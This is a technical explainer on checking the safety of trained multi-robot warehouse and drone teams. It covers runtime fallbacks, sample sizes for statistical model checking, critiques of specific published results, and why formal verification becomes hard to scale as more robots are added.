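Wete and colleagues' model handles events that its designers anticipated. When a robot is interrupted, the current state changes, but the rules and the collision list stay the same. If someone moves a fixture and two paths now overlap, the program will still offer the dangerous assignment. Wete and colleagues acknowledge that a model can become outdated in this way, and they leave updating its constraints during operation to future work. STARs are somewhat more adaptable, since they can exclude an action that a fault has made unavailable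 or combine two templates to add a new goal. The guarantee then holds only if, at the moment of the change, the robot is in a state from which it can still meet all its goals.

### When to verify again

Many changes don't require a new check, and an engineer can decide in advance which ones do.

| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| A robot fails, and the model includes failures | Update the current state |
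| A measured rate changes but stays within the range already checked | Continue and keep measuring |
| A rate leaves that range | Check again with the new range |
| The robots do something the model rules out | Repair the model, then check again |
| The team gets a new policy or new driving software | Measure the affected probabilities, then check again |
| The warehouse gets a new layout, robot or requirement | Rebuild the affected part of the model, then check again |
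| The shield intervenes much more often than before | Find out whether the policy, a sensor or the model is at fault |

At the crossing, if robot 2's sensor wrongly reports a clear way with probability e, the collision probability is 0.2e. A limit of 0.01 per crossing therefore holds for any e up to 0.05. If the engineer works this out before the robots start, a rise from 2% to 3% needs no new check, while a rise to 6% does. The full procedure is:

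1. Before deployment, find the range of each important probability for which the requirements hold.
2. Design a fallback and check it separately.
3. When a trigger occurs, switch to the fallback before looking for the cause.
4. Repair the model and repeat every check.
5. If the policy has changed or no longer satisfies the requirements, correct it and test it again.
6. Switch all the affected robots back together.

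The time the engineer has for steps 4 and 5 depends on the fallback. If the robots kept using the dirty sensor, each crossing would have a collision probability of 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012. They would use up an allowance of 0.1 expected collisions after about eight crossings, or 12 minutes. Wete and colleagues' statistical check of the welding cell, which samples runs instead of analysing every state, took about four seconds and would fit within that time. Computing the largest STARs shield took an hour, which would be too long.

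Gathering data can take much longer than running the check. The 385 crossings that set off the alarm would include about 23 wrong reports, which would put the true error rate between 4% and 9%. This range includes the 5% limit, so the engineer can't yet tell whether the requirement holds.

A better fallback removes the time pressure. Robot 2 could ignore its sensor and wait for robot 1 to confirm by radio that it has crossed. In the model, this has no collision risk, so the check can take as long as it needs, although traffic is slower. The fallback must not depend on the part that has failed, and the robots must be able to switch to it safely from wherever they are. Stopping every robot is unsafe if one is moving too fast to stop before the crossing. The robots already in the crossing should clear it, and the others should wait.

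*MAMPS* (multi-agent model predictive shielding) applies a similar idea at every step. The robots use the learned policy whenever the method can guarantee its safety, and a backup policy otherwise. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* describes, in its survey of earlier work, a multi-agent version of such shielding in which only some of the agents need to use the backup. In a warehouse, for example, robots in distant aisles could keep using the learned policy when a fault occurs at one crossing.

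Switching back from the fallback is also risky. Suppose the old rule gives priority to robot 1 and the new one gives it to robot 2. If robot 2 receives the update first, each robot believes it has priority, and both may go. If robot 1 receives it first, each yields to the other, and both wait. Each rule would pass its own check, but neither check covers a team that mixes the two. The robots should stay in the fallback until all of them have confirmed the new rule.

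## Testing whether the trained team is safe

A monitor and a fallback limit the damage that a bad policy can do, but whoever approves the robots also needs evidence about the trained policies themselves. In *Runtime Verification-Based Safe MARL for Optimized Safety Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems*, Liu and Li compare SCPO with three other training algorithms:

| Training steps (millions) | SCPO | SEAC | SNAC | IAC |
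|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| 20 | 2 | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| 30 | 1 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 40 | 1 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| 60 | 0 | 9 | 14 | 17 |
| 70 | 0 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| 80 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 15 |

The column headings name the algorithms but not the quantity measured. The values fall with training and are lowest for SCPO, so they are presumably counts of something bad, such as collisions or broken constraints. How strongly the zeros suggest safety depends on what was counted and over how many episodes.

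The numbers are also surprisingly smooth. None of them rises, and IAC's falls by exactly one in each of the last six intervals. A raw count that averages 18 would typically vary by about four (√18) between batches of runs, so these look more like rounded averages over many episodes. If so, SCPO's 0 could be any average below 0.5, and there could still be nearly one event every two episodes.

### What a collision is in the simulator

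Liu and Li refer to RWARE, an open-source simulator in which robots fetch requested shelves, bring them to a workstation and return them to an empty place. *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments*, an introduction by its developers, lists preset warehouses from 10 × 11 to 16 × 29 squares. Researchers can also change the number of robots and requested shelves, and the developers insist that they report these settings. Two robots in the largest warehouse would rarely meet, so a low count there would be weak evidence that the team is safe. Liu and Li name two players in their three rPATL queries, but they may have trained a different number of robots.

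RWARE also resolves collisions itself. When several robots try to enter the same square, it lets one in, preferring a robot that is blocking others. Two robots never share a square, even if they choose their actions at random, so a count of shared squares would be 0 for all four algorithms. Numbers like 15 or 23 would have to come from something else, such as attempts to enter the same square, or from a modified simulator. Attempts are worth counting, but not as collisions, since only one in five joint entries at the crossing ends in a collision.

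### What the comparison can credit

The three baselines come from Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. All three train a policy together with a critic, but they use the robots' experience differently:

- Independent Actor-Critic (IAC) gives each robot its own policy, which learns only from that robot's experience and treats the other robots as part of the environment.
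- Shared Network Actor-Critic (SNAC) trains one policy on everyone's experience and copies it to every robot.
- Shared Experience Actor-Critic (SEAC) gives each robot its own policy but lets it learn from the others' experience too. It weights each borrowed action by how likely the learner was to choose it. If robot 2 chose "go" with probability 0.5 and robot 1 would have chosen it with probability 0.1, robot 1 gives that experience a weight of 0.2.

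None of these algorithms has a safety limit. In standard RWARE, a robot earns a reward of 1 for each delivery and loses only time in a conflict. We should therefore expect an algorithm with a safety limit to beat them on safety.

SCPO differs from the baselines in two ways at once, and the comparison covers only two of the four combinations:

| | Without a verified model | With a verified model |
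|---|---|---|
| **No cost limit** | SEAC, SNAC, IAC | Not in the table |
| **Cost limit** | Not in the table | SCPO |

The lower left cell could hold SCPO without its verification stage, or MACPO. Liu and Li cite *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control*, so they knew of a competing method with safety constraints. The upper right cell could hold SEAC restricted to the actions that the verified model allows. If SCPO without verification also reached 0 at 50 million steps, the verified model would have added nothing to the final result, although it might have prevented conflicts earlier in training. Without these runs, we can't tell whether verification caused the improvement.

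The results table also leaves out the number of deliveries, and a team can lower its conflict count simply by doing less. For example, a team that has 1 conflict while delivering 2 shelves has a tenth as many conflicts as a team that has 10 while delivering 40, but twice as many per delivery.

The baselines give some reason to suspect such an effect. On the hardest of their RWARE tasks, Christianos and colleagues found that SEAC's final returns were about 70% higher than IAC's and 160% higher than SNAC's. SNAC therefore delivered the least of the three, yet its numbers are lower than IAC's throughout Liu and Li's table. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (2022) attributes SNAC's poor results to identical policies, which can cause delays through frequent collisions or deadlocks. Deadlocked robots deliver nothing and may have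 few new conflicts, which could explain SNAC's lower numbers. This is only a possible explanation, because the experiments may have used different layouts, and Liu and Li's table doesn't include the delivery counts needed to settle it.

### How many runs are enough

Statistical model checking treats each run as a trial that either satisfies or violates a requirement. The engineer fixes the policy, runs the team n times, checks each run against a formula such as `!"collision" U "done"` with a time limit, and uses the results to estimate the probability that the team satisfies it. This needs only a simulator or the robots, not a list of every state, so it can test the neural networks directly. However, it gives a confidence level instead of a proof, and sampled runs don't cover the worst an opponent could do.

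If the true collision probability is p, then n independent runs contain no collision with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper limit that n clean runs support at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a collision | Upper limit on the collision probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 299 | 0.01 |
| 2,995 | 0.001 |

If a policy's collision probability is 0.01 or more, it has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a collision. The chance that a policy that passes is safe also depends on how many of the policies the engineer tests are unsafe, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

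The test can also fail good policies. A policy with a true collision probability of 0.004, well within the limit of 0.01, gets through 299 runs without a collision only 30% of the time. The engineer can allow some collisions by doing more runs. At most one collision in 473 runs, or two in 628, supports the same limit. The same policy passes the 628-run version 54% of the time.

The engineer has to choose one of these tests before starting. If they extended the test from 299 runs to 473 after a collision, and then to 628 if necessary, a policy with a collision probability of exactly 0.01 would have three chances to pass, and its chance of passing would rise from 5% to about 9%.

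### Independent runs and a fixed policy

These calculations assume that every run has the same collision probability and that no run affects another. Suppose the floor is wet one day in ten, and the robots collide in 10% of runs on wet days and never on dry ones. The overall collision probability is 0.01. If the engineer does all 299 runs on one day, there is a 90% chance that the day is dry and the test finds no collisions, instead of the calculated 5%. The engineer needs to spread the runs over many days. In a simulator, each run needs its own random seed, because runs with the same seed and starting state may be identical.

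The test's starting states should also match those in the warehouse. Manganaris and colleagues list poor generalisation to unfamiliar settings as a known weakness of neural-network policies, and a test under the training conditions won't reveal it.

A policy is fixed when training is off and the robots use the same software and degree of randomness as they will in deployment. SCPO's four zeros, from 50 to 80 million steps, come from four stages of training, so they can't be combined into one larger test of the last policy.

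Choosing a policy after looking at its test results causes a similar problem. Suppose an engineer saves 20 versions of a policy during training, each with a true collision probability of 0.01, and tests each one in 299 independent runs. There is a 64% chance that at least one version has no collisions in its runs. The engineer can use those runs to choose a version but needs new runs to test it.

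Completing 299 clean runs with one policy also doesn't show that the training method is reliable, because training again from another seed produces a different policy. To judge the method, a reader needs separate results for several training seeds. Christianos and colleagues averaged their results over five seeds.

### Bayesian model checking

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Model Checking* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021; first released in 2020) includes the confidence in the requirement. For example, the engineer must be 95% confident that a run is safe with probability at least 0.99. At first, every value for the probability of a safe run is treated as equally plausible, and this belief is updated after each run. After s safe runs and v violations, the belief is a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution, and the confidence is the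 share of that distribution above 0.99. With no violations, the confidence equals 1 − 0.99^(s+1) and reaches 95% after 298 runs, one fewer than before.

Their program stops as soon as it is 95% confident that the policy meets the requirement or 95% confident that it doesn't. With a requirement this strict, the rule as written rejects every policy after the first run. Even if that run is safe, the confidence that the policy meets the requirement is only 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02, so the confidence that it fails is about 98%. This happens because the starting belief puts 99% of its weight on probabilities below 0.99. An engineer can require a minimum number of runs before the program may reject a policy, or start from a less pessimistic belief. Checking after every run also gives a borderline policy repeated chances to pass, as in the example with 299, 473 and 628 runs.

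Belzner and Wirsing use the same confidence during training to weight reward against cost. When confidence is low, training concentrates on avoiding violations, and as confidence rises, it shifts towards reward. Ten runs without a violation give a confidence of only about 0.10, so a short lucky streak shifts training only slightly towards reward. They report that the method produced policies that met their probability limits with the required confidence.

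Belzner and Wirsing verify the policy again after training because it keeps changing during training. Their theory, like the one behind STARs, covers only a single decision-maker.

### Checking a decision tree in place of the network

Sampling can show that a network rarely causes collisions, but not why. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copy each drone's neural network into a decision tree and check the tree with PRISM. The tree picks an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. Teams of three, five or seven simulated drones had 200 steps to find three targets on a 20 × 20 grid, and the drones sent one another short coded messages.

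For each drone, they trained the tree on 100,000 of the network's decisions. With only the drone's raw observations, the tree matched the network on 78.2% of new decisions. Adding features such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received raised this to 97.9% for five drones. They then turned the trees into a probabilistic model, used it to calculate the collision probability for each pair of drones, and added up these probabilities. If the figures for the pairs are right, the team's collision probability is at most this sum. Those figures are partly estimates, because the model replaces the other drones with random behaviour fitted to 1,000 recorded runs.

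Farooq and Iqbal report that the five-drone team met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The count of 16 looks too high. One requirement is to capture at least three targets with probability 0.70, and another is to capture all the targets with probability 0.50. These describe the same event, because there are only three targets and both requirements have the same 200-step limit. The reported probability of that event is 0.438, which is below both thresholds, so the team met at most 15 requirements.

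They also ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared six of the requirements:

| Event | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the grid | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Keeping the minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Capturing at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Capturing all the targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Capturing a target in coordination | 82.4% | 86.1% |

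The network did better than the tree in every row, but the safety figures differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. The comparison leaves out two safety requirements for which only the tree has figures: deadlock (0.8%), which would matter a great deal in a warehouse, and staying in communication (94.3%).

The tree's result doesn't prove anything about the network. The two disagree on 2.1% of decisions, or about four per drone in a 200-step run, so most runs probably include an action the tree would not have chosen. The effect of these disagreements on safety depends on where they occur. At the crossing, a network that entered too early in 2% of cases would bring back the 0.004 collision risk of the faulty sensor, even if the tree always waited. For the drones, only 7% of the disagreements occurred within two squares of another drone, which helps to explain why the safety figures are so close.

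Farooq and Iqbal prove a worst-case bound by adding the disagreement rate for every step to the tree's collision probability. Over 200 steps, this gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any collision probability, as they acknowledge. For seven drones, they calculate a worst-case error of 1.68 percentage points in the collision probability and wrongly conclude that the total stays well below the 1% limit. Adding that error to their estimate of 0.41% gives about 2.1%.

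The direct test is better evidence about the network's collision risk. If the 10,000 episodes were independent, a rate of 0.2% gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.13% to 0.31%, well below the limit. The tree is more useful for finding out why a policy behaves a certain way. For example, when the drones failed to take on different roles, Farooq and Iqbal could see that the tree had no feature for an assigned role. An engineer could also run the trees on the drones instead of the networks, which would remove the disagreement between tree and network but not the errors in the model of the other drones or the grid.

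### Tests on physical robots

Farooq and Iqbal's drones moved on a grid with no wind, momentum or sensor noise, and always started at random positions. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Behavior-Based Cooperative Navigation*, Dawood, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained robots to move in formation while a predictive controller blocked actions that could lead to collisions. They report no collisions in simulation or with real robots. Choi and colleagues tested their layered method by flying hand-sized Crazyflie drones.

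The sample-size calculation also applies to physical robots, so 20 clean runs on a real floor support only a limit of 0.14. At five minutes each, 299 runs would take about 25 hours, which is reasonable for a warehouse but may be too much for a research paper. Engineers can still use fewer runs to check the simulator. If the simulator gives a braking distance of 40 cm and the robots need 60 cm on a dusty floor, a few dozen stops will reveal the difference, and the engineer can correct the simulator before repeating the large test in simulation. For the most dangerous cases, one real robot can drive towards a simulated one, so that a mistake damages nothing.

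### Evidence to ask for

A reader who has to judge a claim that a trained team is safe should ask for:

1. The exact event that counts as a violation, and what the simulator does when it occurs.
2. The layout, the number of robots, the length of a run and the starting positions.
3. The number of test runs with the policy fixed, and the number with a violation, not a rounded average.
4. Separate results for each training seed, including any that failed.
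5. Deliveries in the same runs, and how often the robots got stuck.
6. The same algorithm without the verified model, and another algorithm with a safety limit, both with the same amount of training.
7. How often the trained robots do something that the checked model forbids, especially close to one another.
8. Runs with dirty sensors, late messages, wet floors and crowded starting positions.
9. Runs on physical robots, with the total hours, the number of collisions and every occasion when a person had to step in.

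## What happens as the number of robots grows

Most of the examples so far have had two robots, but a busy warehouse may have dozens. As robots are added, the engineer has to build and check a larger game, the learning algorithm has to train more policies, and the robots have to coordinate with more neighbours while they work. Checking the game becomes impractical first, often at the third robot.

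### Counting states and joint actions

Suppose a warehouse has 100 cells, and the model records each robot's cell, its heading (one of four) and whether it carries a load. One robot has 100 × 4 × 2 = 800 states. For each of these, a second robot can be in any of its 800 states, so two robots have 800² = 640,000 joint states and n robots have 800ⁿ. If each robot has five actions, n robots have 5ⁿ joint actions.

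| Robots | States | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 5 |
| 2 | 640,000 | 25 |
| 3 | 512 million | 125 |
| 10 | about 10²⁹ | 9.8 million |

Two robots can't share a cell, but excluding the states in which they do removes only 1% of the states for two robots, leaving 633,600, and 3% for three, leaving about 497 million.

PRISM-games stores a concurrent game explicitly, as a table of transitions. If each joint action has one possible result and each entry takes 12 bytes, two robots need 640,000 × 25 × 12 bytes, or 192 MB. Three robots need 768 GB. Each additional robot multiplies the memory needed by 4,000, because it multiplies the number of states by 800 and the number of joint actions by 5.

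The number of states grows further if the model also records which of 20 shelves customers have requested. Each shelf doubles the number, so a model with a single robot has 839 million states.

### What model checkers have handled

An early rPATL benchmark from Chen and colleagues modelled households that share a local power supply, with one player for each household:

| Players | States | Time to check (seconds) |
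|---|---|---|
| 5 | 743,904 | 61.9 |
| 6 | 2,384,369 | 221.7 |
| 7 | 6,241,312 | 1,054.8 |

Computers are faster now, so the growth matters more than the times themselves. Two extra players multiplied the number of states by 8.4 and the time by 17. Each household multiplied the states by only about three, compared with 800 for a warehouse robot, so a check with seven households doesn't show that one with seven robots is feasible. The games were also turn-based, which makes them easier to solve.

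For concurrent games, Kwiatkowska and colleagues published these times with PRISM-games 3.0 in 2020:

| Game | Players | States | Query | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots on a grid | 2 | 159,202 | one robot against the other | 1.9 minutes |
| Two robots on a grid | 2 | 159,202 | equilibrium | 18 minutes |
| Investors and market | 3 | 1,398,441 | one investor against the rest | 17 minutes |
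| Investors and market | 3 | 478,761 | equilibrium | 3.6 hours |
| Unpaid services | 7 | 2,993,308 | the user against the providers | 18 minutes |
| Radio channel | 3 | 3,334,681 | equilibrium | 52 minutes |

The robots' game has just under 400² = 160,000 states, which suggests that the states include the positions of two robots on a 20 × 20 grid but not their headings or loads. A third robot on that grid would raise the number of states to about 64 million, 19 times as many as in the largest game in the table.

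Grouping the players into two coalitions doesn't reduce their joint actions. If robot 1 plays against nine others with five moves each, the nine have 5⁹ = 1,953,125 combined moves, and the checker has to solve a matrix game with five rows and nearly two million columns for every state in every round. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that the number of players has no major effect on the time, because the checker groups them into two coalitions. But their seven-player game avoids such large matrices because it offers few choices, with fewer than four transitions per state, compared with about 68 in the game with two robots.

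Robots with separate goals are even harder to analyse. To find Nash equilibria with more than two players, the method that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe goes through every support, which specifies the actions that each player uses with positive probability. A robot with five actions has 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible sets of actions, so three robots have 31³ = 29,791 supports in each state, and the checker may have to solve a nonlinear problem for each. If the robots can receive a shared signal, the checker can look for a correlated equilibrium that maximises their total payoff instead. This is much easier because it needs only one linear program per state, with a variable for each joint action. Three robots need 125 variables, although ten would need 9.8 million.

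*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) extends PRISM-games to two-player games in which the engineer knows each probability only within a margin, such as 0.2 ± 0.05. The benchmarks for players with opposite goals include games with over 2 million states and 10 million transitions. The program computed equilibria within two hours on games with up to 0.4 million states. The running time again depended more on the number of actions per player or coalition than on the number of states. These games are no larger than those of 2020, but one check now covers a range of probabilities. This would suit the crossing, where 100 trials gave an interval of 0.13 to 0.29.

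By these figures, an engineer can probably check the 100-cell warehouse with two robots. With three robots, the game has about 150 times as many states as the largest concurrent game in the 2020 table.

### The size of Liu and Li's team

The three queries in *Runtime Verification-Based Safe MARL for Optimized Safety Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems* name `player1` and `player2`. If each player is one robot, Liu and Li verified a team of two. But a player can control several modules of a PRISM-games model, so each player could also be a group of robots, and the queries don't show which is the case. The results also omit the number of states, which would have shown how much the check covered.

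Liu and Li don't give a team size for the training results either, so we can't tell whether the team that reached 0 in the comparison with SEAC, SNAC and IAC had as many robots as the verified game. If they trained more robots than they verified, the check didn't cover situations that need a third robot, such as two robots blocking the ends of an aisle while another is inside. Their results neither support nor rule out using the method on larger teams.

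### Merging states that differ only in names

If the robots are identical, "robot 1 in cell 5, robot 2 in cell 9" and "robot 2 in cell 5, robot 1 in cell 9" have the same future apart from the names, so symmetry reduction stores only one of them. With n robots, up to n! states merge into one. This reduces the number of states from 640,000 to 320,400 for two robots, and from 512 million to about 86 million for three. For ten robots, it reduces about 10²⁹ states to about 3 × 10²², which is still far too many to store.

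The robots also have to be interchangeable in every respect that the model records. A fixed priority for robot 1 removes the symmetry between the two robots at the crossing, and so does giving each robot its own delivery. A query that singles out robot 1, such as `<<p1>> Pmax=? [ F x1=1 ]`, leaves only the other robots interchangeable. The need for interchangeable robots conflicts with the training stage, where robots that shared one policy needed a number or a position to take on different roles. An engineer can keep some of the symmetry by basing priority on a state that any robot can be in, such as "has waited longest", but then the model has to record waiting times.

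### Using zones in place of cells

A coarser model can shrink the game much more. An engineer could divide the warehouse into ten zones, drop headings and loads, and record only how many robots are in each zone. Ten robots would then have C(19, 9) = 92,378 states, fewer than the PRISM model has for two robots on their grid.

This model is suitable for questions about congestion, such as whether a controller can keep every zone to at most two robots while all ten eventually reach the packing stations. It can't show whether two robots in the same zone collide, because it doesn't record their positions within the zone. To account for collisions, the engineer would have to add a collision probability for shared zones, which depends on the trained policies, or allow only one robot per zone. An average probability can understate the risk in the most dangerous case, as the earlier example of the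 merged waiting positions showed.

With 100 robots, the same ten zones give about 4 × 10¹² states, so counting the identical robots in each zone postpones the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Looking only at nearby robots

If every robot moves at most one cell per step, two robots more than 2k cells apart can't collide within k steps. To check robot 1 for collisions over the next three steps, an engineer can therefore leave out every robot more than six cells away. The check must still allow the nearby robots every available move, because their choices may depend on the robots left out.

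How much this helps depends on crowding. Even for a single step, the model has to include every robot within two cells. On an open grid, 12 other cells lie within that distance. In a quiet aisle, one of them may hold a robot, but near a packing station most may be full, making the local game as large as those the engineer wanted to avoid.

A local check also can't show that the robots will make their deliveries, because a traffic jam, unlike a collision, can involve robots that never come near one another. Suppose a robot on a one-way loop of 20 cells may move only if the cell ahead is empty. If an engineer models four neighbouring robots and treats the rest of the loop as free, all four keep moving forever in the model. But if the loop actually holds 20 robots, none of them can ever move.

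### Checking the robots two at a time

Ten robots form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Each pair has a game with 640,000 states, about four times as many as PRISM's grid game, which took about two and a half minutes to build and check. If the time grew in proportion to the states, building and checking one pair's game would take about ten minutes, and all 45 would take seven or eight hours. If the robots were identical and had the same tasks, one check could cover every pair.

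To combine the results, the engineer can use the union bound:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(robots i and j collide), summed over all pairs.

If the whole team has a limit of 0.01, an equal division gives each pair 0.01/45 ≈ 0.00022.

| Robots | Pairs | Limit per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0033 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.00022 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.000008 |

At the crossing, robot 2's faulty sensor caused a collision with probability 0.004, well within the limit of 0.01 for two robots. Ten robots form 45 pairs, and if the same limit is divided equally among them, 0.004 is 18 times what each pair is allowed. To meet that stricter limit, the sensor could be wrong at most about once in 900 reports, compared with once in 20 for two robots.

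Pairs that can never meet don't need a share. If walls or fixed routes mean that each of the ten robots can meet only four others, only 20 pairs need a share, and each can have 0.0005. The bound can also be much stricter than necessary. For example, if a rare lighting failure made all 45 pairs collide, and they never collided otherwise, the team's collision probability would be no larger than that of a single pair.

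The union bound is always valid, but it needs the probability that two robots collide while the other eight are present, which may differ from the probability in a game with only two robots. Suppose robot 2 reliably waits when only robot 1 is near, but a third robot behind it makes it enter too early in 1% of crossings. The collision probability for robots 1 and 2 is then 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, nine times the allowance, and a game with only those two robots would miss it. The engineer can avoid this by checking every move that robots 1 and 2 might make, with an empty coalition, so that the result holds whatever prompts them to move. This is a stronger check than modelling the other robots as moving randomly, as Farooq and Iqbal did for the other drones.

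### When the pairs give contradictory orders

Strategies that are safe for each pair of robots may not work for the whole team. Suppose three robots share a crossing with room for one, and the engineer has chosen a priority for each pair separately. Robot 1 yields to robot 2, robot 2 yields to robot 3, and robot 3 yields to robot 1. Each pair passes its check because one robot crosses and the other follows. But when all three arrive together, each waits for another and none ever moves.

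Such circles arise easily. If a coin toss decided which robot had priority in each of the 45 pairs among ten robots, the chance of avoiding every circle would be 10!/2⁴⁵, or about one in ten million. Ranking all the robots in a single order, such as by time of arrival, removes the circles and still gives each pair a clear rule.

Contradictions between safe movements are harder to remove. If robot 1 is in a narrow aisle with robot 2 approaching from the left and robot 3 from the right, the strategy for robots 1 and 2 moves robot 1 to the right, while the strategy for robots 1 and 3 moves it to the left. No ordering of these two instructions will help if the other robots keep coming. Choi and colleagues warn about such conflicting constraints. For a single aisle, an engineer can sometimes check all three robots together. If the aisle has ten cells and the model leaves out headings and loads,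 the game has at most 1,000 states.

### Sampling the whole team

Statistical model checking doesn't need a list of states. The 299 collision-free runs that support a collision limit of 0.01 are enough for a team of two robots or two hundred, although each run takes longer to simulate with more robots. Sampling the whole team is also better than sampling the pairs, since a limit of 0.00022 per pair would require about 13,500 collision-free runs.

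The method can be fast enough to use during operation. Gu, Hunt and colleagues run probabilistic models alongside a robot swarm to help its human operator anticipate whether a task or the whole mission will succeed. Statistical model checking gives approximate predictions in at most one second.

Sampling tests only fixed policies, so it can't replace the check before training. A few hundred runs may also miss a situation where ten robots block one another.

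### Training with local information

The computation needed for training grows much more slowly because the algorithm never lists the joint states or joint actions. Each robot's network produces five action probabilities, so ten robots need 50 probabilities, even though the game has 9.8 million joint actions.

Learning still becomes harder as robots are added. Suppose the robots share a team reward, and each robot's deliveries vary independently with the same variance. The variance of the team's total is then proportional to the number of robots. To detect the same improvement by one robot, the algorithm needs about five times as many runs with ten robots as with two. Each run also contains five times as much experience, so the total computation grows roughly 25-fold. Congestion can make this worse, but the increase is still far smaller than the growth in the number of states.

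Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Verified Safe Neural Network Controllers for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, propose a method for teams of many sizes. They assume each robot observes only its own position and those of its neighbours, so the input to its policy depends on how many neighbours it has and not on the size of the team. Each robot learns two networks together, a controller that sets its acceleration and a control barrier function, h, that scores the positions of the robot and its neighbours.

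Their theorem guarantees that the team never collides if every robot's h meets three conditions:

1. h is at least 0 in every starting position.
2. h is below 0 in every dangerous position.
3. Wherever h is at least 0, its rate of change plus λh is positive, for some fixed λ > 0.

The third condition makes h fall more slowly as it approaches 0, so it never drops below 0. For example, let h be the distance between two robots minus 1 m, with λ = 1 per second. At 3 m, h is 2 m, and the robots may approach each other at just under 2 m/s. At 1.5 m, they may approach at just under 0.5 m/s.

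Zhang and colleagues also widen the dangerous zone to allow for bad moves. They assume that in each time step a robot moves straight at its nearest neighbour with probability β. If K is the distance that the robots must keep, v their top speed, Δt the length of a step and p the acceptable collision probability, the wider distance is

K + v·Δt · log(p) / log(β).

With K = 0.5 m, v = 2 m/s, Δt = 0.1 s and β = 0.1, a limit of p = 0.01 gives a separation of 0.9 m. The stricter limit of 0.00022 for one pair among ten robots gives 1.23 m. By this formula, each pair in a much larger team needs only 33 cm more separation. The increase is small because the formula treats bad moves as independent, which makes several in a row very unlikely. But a robot with a blind sensor or a stuck motor may make the same bad move at every step, and the extra 33 cm wouldn't prevent the collision.

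A network that does well in training may still break the three conditions in some positions. To look for such failures, the researchers copy h into a simpler network and check the copy with Marabou, a program that analyses neural networks. They use any counterexamples to train h further. Marabou checks that the copy is at least 0 in starting positions, below 0 in dangerous ones and at least 0 in the positions that the researchers define as safe. These checks leave out the theorem's third condition, which connects h to the way the robots move. Training enforces that condition only in the positions it has sampled. Even if the copy passes, that doesn't prove that h meets the conditions Marabou checked.

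In tests on robots moving into formation and in simulations of outdoor drones, the method had very low reported collision rates at various team sizes. The rates were not zero, as they would have been if the theorem had applied in full to these controllers.

### Why larger training runs don't enlarge the check

A batch of 1,000 training runs with 200 steps each visits at most 200,000 joint states. That may be enough to improve the policies of ten robots, because a network generalizes from one state to similar ones. A model checker that works through the full game must compute a value for each of the roughly 10²⁹ states, and the value of one state proves nothing about a similar one.

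Verifying the policies after training doesn't solve this. Fixed policies leave no choices to analyse, so there are no matrix games to solve, but every combination of positions that the robots can reach is still a separate state. Liu and Li's method also requires the game to pass verification before training begins, so the checker's capacity limits how many robots the verified game can include, even if SCPO can train more.

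The barrier functions suggest one way round this, which is to check one robot at a time. Marabou analyses a single robot's network, with its neighbours as input. Doubling the number of robots in the warehouse therefore at most doubles the number of networks to check, and each network's input stays the same size as long as no robot has more neighbours than before. But the engineer gives up most of what rPATL offers. A barrier function can't be used to calculate the probability of delivery within an hour or to work out what a coalition can achieve against an uncooperative forklift.

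An engineer can also model a shared place instead of the robots that use it. Suppose a traffic controller admits one robot at a time to the crossing. The model then needs only the number of robots waiting and whether the crossing is occupied, which gives at most 102 states for up to 50 waiting robots. Checking this model can cover collisions and queue length, and training can then apply the same rule to every robot. The result holds for each crossing separately. If robots leaving one crossing have to queue for the next, a circle of full queues can still bring them all to a stop, as in the full loop.

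### Traffic between more robots

Once the robots start work, communication also grows with the size of the team. If every robot sends its position to every other robot, ten robots exchange 90 messages per update and 100 robots exchange 9,900. If each robot sent its position to only four neighbours, 100 robots would exchange 400. A central shield needs only one report from each robot, but it has to correct joint actions for the whole team, which is why ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided their shield by region.

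Robots also block one another, even with perfect communication and no collisions. In the one-way loop of 20 cells, suppose every robot moves whenever the cell ahead was empty at the start of the step. Once the traffic settles, the number of robots that move in each step equals the number of robots or the number of empty cells, whichever is smaller.

| Robots in the loop | Robots that move per step |
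|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 5 |
| 19 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 |

Once the loop has ten robots, each additional one lowers total throughput because it slows the others by more than it contributes. Removing five robots from a loop of 15 would double throughput and leave a smaller game to verify.
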